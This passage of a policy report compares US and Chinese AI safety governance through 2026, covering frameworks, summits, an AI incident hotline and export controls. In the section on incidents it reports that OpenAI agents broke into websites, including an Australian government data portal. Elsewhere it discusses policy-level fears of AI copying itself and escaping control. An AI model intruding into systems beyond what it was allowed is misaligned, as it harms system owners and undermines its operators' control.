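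### Statements on extreme risk

An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), covered only the most extreme dangers. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by officials, leading academics and people at AI companies, and concluded that experts in both countries worried about artificial general intelligence, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. The Chinese examples include a paper by Peking University computer scientists, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. None of the American statements quoted in the results mentions an intelligence explosion, although several mention existential risk or loss of control.

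Wasil and Durgin searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. A search like this will find worried people in almost any country with a large AI industry. It also doesn't compare the two governments very well, because many of the Chinese speakers are professors, while the American material comes mostly from members of Congress and witnesses at congressional hearings, one of whom was Bengio, who works in Canada.

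In its 2024 standard for generative AI, the Chinese committee TC260 told companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also listed content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks, including anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies had to suspend any user who entered "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

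Siddiqui and colleagues translate the standard's title as "Basic Safety Requirements", and Wasil and Durgin translate it as "Security Requirements". Both are fair, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese official who reports progress on AI *anquan* may mean progress in preventing accidents, keeping out hackers or blocking political speech. A count of references to "AI safety" in Chinese policy would include all three.

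### What Washington put in place of the Biden order

Trump rescinded Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, so a text that Siddiqui and colleagues relied on heavily was no longer in force when their paper appeared. The three pillars of his July 2025 AI Action Plan were faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security, according to New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Accompanying orders covered exports of American AI technology, permits for data centres, and "unbiased AI" in federal purchasing.

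The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about one kind of danger, cyberattacks. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies must also set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order forbids using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process for new models.

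A few days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. He told them to adopt AI faster and to make sure their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

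That definition would suit many researchers who fear loss of control, but the memorandum applies it only to the government's own systems. It also addresses a different kind of control, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The instruction includes foreign "AI governance and policies", so American intelligence agencies could treat some Chinese AI rules as threats.

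In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the two directives as a turn towards caution after a period in which Washington placed relatively few restrictions on companies. Xiao sees them as part of a convergence with Beijing on safety. Both have a point, since the White House takes some dangers seriously enough to want frontier models tested before release. But the testing is voluntary, and the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up military and intelligence use of AI.

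### What Chinese drafters added

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers a much wider range of risks. TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released it in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly 30 risks in the framework, including job losses and the misuse of open-source models.

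The framework discusses chemical and biological weapons in detail, although TC260 had deleted its reference to them from a standard the year before. It warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes that developers keep sensitive material about them out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. The state newspaper China Daily quotes a passage saying that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek outside power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control" (Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

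Sheehan and Singer think the framework is written mainly for a domestic audience, which would make it better evidence of Chinese policy than a document written for foreign readers. The authorities launched it during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. TC260 had already used the first version to plan technical standards, and ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

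But the framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer note that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules. They do not expect that to change, and judge that Beijing still gives more weight to AI's economic benefits than to its risks. Extreme risks also get less attention in other official texts. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI that adds no legal requirements, and that official guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Another issue reports that China's arms control white paper discusses AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not with other weapons or cyber misuse. It also describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank, which ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

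Chinese policy is still changing quickly. AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September on version 3.0 of the framework and on warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and AI-assisted biology.

Beijing's international documents put more stress on development. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which Wasil and Durgin quote, China called for tests based on levels of risk and said that "no country should be left behind". The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 continued this approach. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) comes from the Shanghai meeting where Xi spoke. Only four of its 15 points are mainly about safety, and most of the others concern innovation, industry, data, energy, trade and help for developing countries. Because it is a chair's statement, it is better evidence of the host's priorities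 than of what the other participants accepted.

### The newer documents compared

The table compares what these documents contain on six subjects. The "June order" and "memorandum" are Trump's two directives of 2026.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The June order provides for classified tests of models, voluntary access for the government and coordinated repair of software flaws | The Shanghai statement warns of threats to critical infrastructure and asks leading AI companies to build in guardrails |
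| Biological weapons | Neither June directive mentions them | Framework 2.0 warns of terrorist use and proposes removing sensitive training data; the Shanghai statement does not mention them |
| Loss of control | The memorandum requires controllable systems in national security agencies; neither directive discusses AI escaping human control | Framework 2.0 proposes final human authority and emergency shut-offs; the Shanghai statement wants AI always under human control |
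| Political content | The memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or embed ideological bias | The TC260 standard treats content that violates socialist values as a main security risk |
| Military use | The memorandum calls for faster adoption, holds commanders accountable and orders an update of the directive on autonomous weapons | The Shanghai statement does not mention it |
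| Access for poorer countries | Neither June directive mentions it; a 2025 order promotes exports of American AI technology | The Shanghai statement calls for equal benefits for the Global South and presents a new Shanghai-based organisation to help close the gap |

Cyberattacks are the clearest area of overlap. Both governments worry about infrastructure that ordinary people depend on. Trump's order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, while the Shanghai statement lists finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Both governments also want to act against criminals who misuse AI. But each would probably find the other's description of the problem somewhat accusatory. Trump's order also aims to protect American technology from theft by "adversaries", a word American officials have applied to Chinese AI. The Shanghai statement calls for "global leading AI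 enterprises", most of which are American, to develop their systems with prudence.

The gap on biological weapons is harder to interpret. The June directives are only part of American policy, so the omission does not show that Washington is unconcerned. It does show a change in what presidential orders on AI security cover. Biden's order included a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data and an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, whereas the tests in Trump's order are only for cyber abilities. China has moved in the opposite direction since 2024, when TC260 deleted its reference.

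The blank on the Chinese side for military use is even weaker evidence, because governments do not normally set out military doctrine at civilian technology conferences. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and aims for a "decisive and enduring" American advantage.

The two governments' rules on political content have different targets. The memorandum limits what American national security agencies may do with AI, while the TC260 standard limits what companies and their users may say through it. Beijing treats unequal access to AI as a problem for global governance, whereas the American export order treats other countries mainly as customers. These differences make it hard to agree on the scope of a treaty about "AI safety", even if officials on both sides worry about the same kinds of cyberattack.

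Both governments also rely mostly on voluntary measures for the most extreme risks and keep their firmer rules for other matters. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include government control of military AI and the ban on ideological bias. China's binding rules deal mainly with content. Trump's June directives, Framework 2.0 and the Shanghai statement do not require private developers to test a model for biological risk or loss of control before releasing it to the public.

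## What have the two governments agreed with each other on AI safety?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the Chinese and American governments agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that officials should meet and warn each other about serious AI incidents. They have not announced a joint limit on what developers in either country may build. The newest agreement, on military decisions, is known only from American officials' descriptions of a private meeting.

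### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023 to 2024

China and the United States were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home according to the level of risk. The declaration set no thresholds and did not require anyone to test a model or hold one back. The two governments have rarely endorsed the same text since, though in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's non-binding resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly.

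Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the risks of advanced systems, while China sent foreign-policy officials who sought relief from American export controls. The governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Because the American specialists had few Chinese counterparts there, the talks were a poor test of whether the two governments' technical staff would have agreed.

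In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The agreement sets a rule of conduct, but a narrow one, because either country could use AI to detect missile launches, pick targets or advise commanders without breaking it, as long as a person made the final decision. The leaders announced no way to check compliance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed.

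After the Geneva talks, the two governments held no formal talks on AI for more than two years. In February 2025 China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, but the United States refused to. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, but official talks on AI did not resume until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Trump travelled to Beijing, both governments had a new reason to talk, because Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. They also had new grievances. The White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent product with Chinese founders.

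The two governments described the result of the summit differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, and he spoke of helping human civilisation to progress. Unlike Bessent's protocol, which would have a definite purpose, a dialogue could cover almost anything. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, for instance, told AFP that the two sides might compare notes on AI and youth unemployment.

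AI also seems to have featured little in the American written record. The Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarises the document the White House issued after the visit. The summary covers trade boards, rare earths, Iran, North Korea, Boeing aircraft and beef, but not AI.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The promised dialogue began as part of trade talks. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's report the next day, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, after several on trade. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry said that He and Bessent had led the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according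 to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva. Neither report names a scientist or an AI official among the participants.

Bessent said that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety emergencies (iFeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, where he said at the welcome ceremony on 24 September that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's statement to the United Nations two days earlier that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

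The written outcome was short. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, in which the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue does not oblige either government to change its views. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same two promises and the same phrase about risks and benefits.

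The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed on "super intelligence", while Trump said on social media only that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed the American account nor called it false. It would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it went on writing "artificial intelligence" itself. This is a reason for care with other agreements that only one side has described.

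The two governments differ more seriously over what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Guo, the Chinese spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

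The table also lists the topics each side has suggested. The Chinese list comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian says it spoke to people involved in China's negotiations. The list is a guide to Chinese thinking, not an official agenda.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
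| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Topics suggested | AI agents beyond anyone's control; cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors; ways of testing models before release | A common scale for grading risks; rules for reporting incidents; a larger say for China and other countries |
| Link to global rules | Must not lead to global governance | One route to global governance, with the UN at the centre |

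The two lists of topics are compatible, since an official who wants to hear about runaway agents will need rules for reporting them. The last row is harder to reconcile, because a successful dialogue would strengthen China's case for wider rules, and that would give Washington a reason to keep the talks small.

### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists piece quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche described the problem it could solve. OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure like this, Washington would have no established way to assure Beijing that nobody had ordered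 an attack.

A telephone line helps only if officials know when to use it. As Berkowitz noted in September, the governments had not explained which events would qualify or what each would tell the other. Stan reports that the American side had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The Chinese account covers models that escape or stop obeying their operators. If a company lost control of a model for a day without any threat to national security, the event might meet only the Chinese test. If a criminal gang shut down a power station using a model that followed its instructions, that might meet only the American one.

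Yuyuan Tantian wants the rules to specify how quickly each side must report, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't comply. This would make reporting mandatory rather than voluntary. It would also be awkward for both governments, because a prompt warning might reveal a secret test or a weakness in a leading company's security.

Governments also depend on companies to tell them when an AI system has escaped, and they can't pass on what a developer hides from them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that GCSP, a Geneva security institute, republished from Forbes. Neither state runs the channel to Beijing, so the federal government would need its own arrangements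 for getting such reports in time.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, shortly before the Shenzhen summit. He said its purpose was to protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that it would let either side warn the other promptly. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

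Bessent's speech went further than the Chinese and American announcements in September, which did not mention testing. But he described an expectation, and the two governments could exchange testing practices while leaving their own developers free to skip the tests.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific economies, their third meeting of the year (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

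The published Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's report, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Xi had said something similar in Washington in September. The quoted passage does not mention the armed forces. It is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Xinhua also presents this as what Xi said the countries should do, not as something the two men agreed.

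Bessent himself described three different rules in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last rule would let a swarm of drones choose its own targets once a general had ordered an offensive, while the first would require a person to take part in each choice of target.

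"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not be in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless there are clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

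Both governments have reasons to keep the rule loose. China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than an enemy, according to Liao. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Two bills from Senator Mark Kelly that aim to preserve human judgment in American military AI have not passed. Trump and Xi may therefore have agreed to a rule that would not require either military to change its plans.

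Trump also made the broader claim that the two leaders would introduce "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail on what Trump and Xi had agreed and had received no answer when it published. Trump's claim is consistent with his rejection of "globalist regulation" at the same summit if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to matching rules in two countries. Without a text, it is hard to tell whether he had any rules in mind.

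### Did the November round take place?

The White House promised the next exchange by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, but Chinese and Taiwanese reports treat the exchange as a separate meeting of officials. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were again preparing the meeting within the trade mechanism.

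UDN describes several rounds of preparation, in person and online, on the agenda and the participants, but does not name anyone who would attend. It names He and Bessent only as the leaders of the September session. Whether officials met on the 27th, and who took part, is unconfirmed. An attendance list, if either government publishes one, would show whether engineers from the two countries' testing bodies took part. They could compare methods, which trade negotiators cannot do very well.

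### Rival measures in the same week

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tseng, also writing for The Epoch Times, lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries promised to protect the technologies that AI supply chains depend on, together with critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications. They also agreed to help enforce one another's rules against "undue access, influence, or control".

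The declaration does not name China, but it refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage from stolen technology. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" over a technology that belongs to all humanity. The State Department proposes five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The United States therefore now has two forums for AI security, one with its partners and one with China, and the forum with its partners has a longer written text. Even those partners do not all use the same term for the technology, since a footnote records that some signatories still say "artificial intelligence".

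The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules at almost the same time. Tseng dates the new rule to 15 November, while a Reuters report on Bessent's CNBC interview gives the 16th. American export controls already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but a company could get round them by renting computing power from a third-country data centre full of American chips. The new rule addresses this workaround. It also targets smuggling, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

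None of this breaks the September agreement, which does not cover chips or alliances, but it does affect how far each side can trust the other with information. In the CNBC interview about the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent also said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is wrong as a general statement, since OpenAI's agents had carried out some of the year's best-known intrusions. His remark also suggests that a Chinese official who reports an incident through the new channel might expect to hear the same claim.

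### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

China has asked for relief from export controls since at least Geneva, and in September Xi urged the two countries to use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. This raises the question of whether the United States should sell China better chips in return for safety commitments.

One argument for offering China chips in exchange for limits on its AI developers is that American controls already slow those developers down, so Beijing has little to gain from accepting further limits unless it gets something in return. The United States could also attach conditions to a sale. If it supplied chips only for known data centres that inspectors could visit, it might learn more about Chinese training runs than it does now.

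Opponents of the bargain point out that China could abandon a safety promise at any time, while the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. Nobody yet has a proven way to verify such a promise, and more computing power would help Chinese companies build the systems it was meant to restrain. Bessent regards the American lead as the "best defense" against dangerous foreign models. At the time of the September summit, American Democrats also warned against loosening restrictions on chip sales, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*

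Sun Chenghao has suggested keeping chips out of the AI talks to create a better atmosphere. The Democrats' position leads to the same practical advice, but their reason is that they want to keep the export controls. If the two countries are equally afraid of a terrorist with a pathogen, neither should need a concession in return for helping to prevent an attack, and a dispute over exports should not stop them from discussing the threat. But chips determine who can train the most dangerous models, so a serious agreement on limits would eventually have to deal with computing power.

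Keeping the AI dialogue separate from the trade talks is difficult because He and Bessent lead both. They also face a deadline, as the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. But the chips on offer may not win many concessions from China. The best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few as the country builds its own supply. Bessent has an interest in showing that the controls cost American companies little. If he is right, though, Washington would have to offer something better than the H200, and the November rule moved in the opposite direction.

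### Are the governments converging, or have they only agreed to talk?

The GCSP article argues that governments with very different political systems are converging on the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It also finds growing agreement on remedies, including tests before release and prompt reporting of incidents. The article appeared in July, and in September the two governments adopted one of those remedies, at least in outline.

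Most of its evidence, however, is domestic measures that countries adopted separately, and some does not come from governments. The Chinese example of testing before release is a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which cannot bind other Chinese developers. The American example is Trump's June order, which lets developers decline to take part. The article also promotes a report by a think tank that wants a global compact on extreme risks, which is a strong reason to emphasise agreement.

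Sceptics of an agreement can point to President Trump's own statements. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". Analysts cited by DNA India expected symbolic agreements at most. Kyle Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, considered a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump was more willing to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. In that case, Trump's support could fade if Chinese companies caught up, which is when an agreement on limits would matter most.

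The two governments agree more on concerns than on remedies, so the optimists and the sceptics are each partly right. Officials in both capitals now name attacks by non-state actors and uncontrolled agents as shared problems, which their representatives failed to do together in Geneva. But the only rule with a clear meaning is the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, and the only joint project is a channel whose purpose has not been publicly defined. Saying that the governments have "only agreed to talk" is still slightly too harsh, because a working channel would require each of them to disclose things it would rather hide.

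Liu Chong, who works at a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two sides agree on shared terms for the risks before they try to agree on red lines. This order makes sense because a ban on "losing control" of an AI system means little if one side counts a model that ignores an instruction and the other counts only a model that has copied itself onto outside computers. In Beijing in 2024, scientists wrote red lines without first defining words such as "unduly". Because of Liu's affiliation, the proposal is a useful sign of what Chinese security officials might accept, but weak evidence of what independent researchers think.

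Starting with vocabulary could also cause delay, because officials can discuss definitions for years while companies keep releasing models. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. The incident channel could combine the two approaches, because it needs only one definition to begin with. Officials could take a few real cases, such as the OpenAI break-ins, and decide for each whether they would have expected a call.

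## How far does each research community stand from its own government?

The gap between researchers and their government is easier to see in the United States than in China. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of American AI companies asked Washington to help create a way of slowing AI development, and in September President Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Also in September, China's Foreign Ministry criticised the American calls for a slowdown, and no prominent Chinese scientist seems to have publicly contradicted it. Chinese scientists may agree with their government, or they may be keeping their disagreements private.

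### What the AI companies' staff asked for

The American request came in a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, puts the later total at 1,324. The signatories he names include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

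The signatories argued that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow all frontier AI development at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to create better AI.

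The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorsed the letter and stressed that it was about preparing for future coordination. Someone who wanted to continue at full speed in 2026 could have signed it. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

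Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The companies can escape it only if someone changes the incentives for all of them, which is largely a job for governments. So the letter was partly an appeal for Washington's help, not only a protest against the state.

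Some of the signatories soon went further. In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that leading companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed putting independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards among developers, and increasing international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed.

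The letter has limits as evidence about American researchers. Its signatories work for companies, some with laboratories abroad, and "employees" need not be scientists. Nobody has published the number who read it and declined to sign. The leading companies could also gain from rules that hold back their rivals. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who see the executives' later calls as an attempt to keep their dominance, and points out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Global Times is a state newspaper with a clear interest in that conclusion, but the companies do have a conflict of interest.

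### How Washington responded

Trump gave his clearest answer after Amodei's essay, in a 14 September call to Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. He told Huang that the United States must beat China and that robots "will not be taking over". He added that critics of AI were helping people who did not want the technology to succeed, possibly including China (Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*).

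Other leading Republicans disagreed with the executives less sharply. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they create, but he also wanted the country to stay ahead of China. Both remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

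By November, Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails" with Xi. That brought him a little closer to the companies' staff on rules for AI, but not on how fast to develop it. A government can require a company to test its models, or restrict what users do with them, without slowing the company's training of stronger ones.

American academics who sign IDAIS statements are further from Washington's position than the company staff who signed the letter. The academics have asked governments for compulsory registration and outside audits of frontier models, whereas Trump's June order forbids officials from using the order to create a compulsory licence. The company staff asked only for help in developing tools, which Washington could agree to without regulating anyone.

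### Slower at home, stricter on China

Wanting AI to slow down does not make an American researcher more open to cooperation with China. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He further asked it to stop Chinese laboratories from "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' answers (TRT Haber, *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*).

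Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma for his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down too. If export controls keep Chinese developers well behind, American companies could take more time for safety and still stay ahead. But the same controls make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement, because a country that accepts a slowdown while it is behind risks staying behind. The case for controls is therefore stronger for people who expect Beijing to refuse anyway than for people who think only a joint slowdown would work.

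Two months after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules along similar lines. Whether or not the essay had any influence, he and the administration largely agreed on chips but disagreed on pace. The request in "Pacing the Frontier" does not mention chips, so people with opposite views on export controls could all sign it.

The American scientists who signed the Venice statement in 2024 asked states to keep safety cooperation separate from competition over capabilities, and Tegmark has argued for this in Washington alongside Chinese colleagues. Amodei's plan instead ties the two together, because it depends on keeping a lead in capabilities. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues measured low trust in the Chinese government among American researchers, which is at least as consistent with Amodei's position as with Tegmark's.

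Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw little conflict in the American argument, because they thought both sides wanted to contain China. That fairly describes Amodei's and Trump's shared aim of staying ahead, but it is too sweeping, because a company that slows its own research gives something up. Altman has said that doing so brought a real competitive disadvantage.

### How China's safety network came about

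China's best-known advocates of AI safety work through institutions that the state funds or supervises. Several belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

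The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute seems to have come from the experts. When Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, some leading Chinese thinkers saw a chance to create a counterpart. Several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. The official explanation of that decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations".

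Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some websites claimed to represent one. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one CnAISDA later used. In November the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. Individual Chinese experts attended some sessions, but China was not among the network's ten founding members, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

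CnAISDA appeared three months later, on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua organised the event, as Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) records. Eight institutions founded the network:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
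- four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

The last of these has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the interests of industrial development among members who are more worried about risk.

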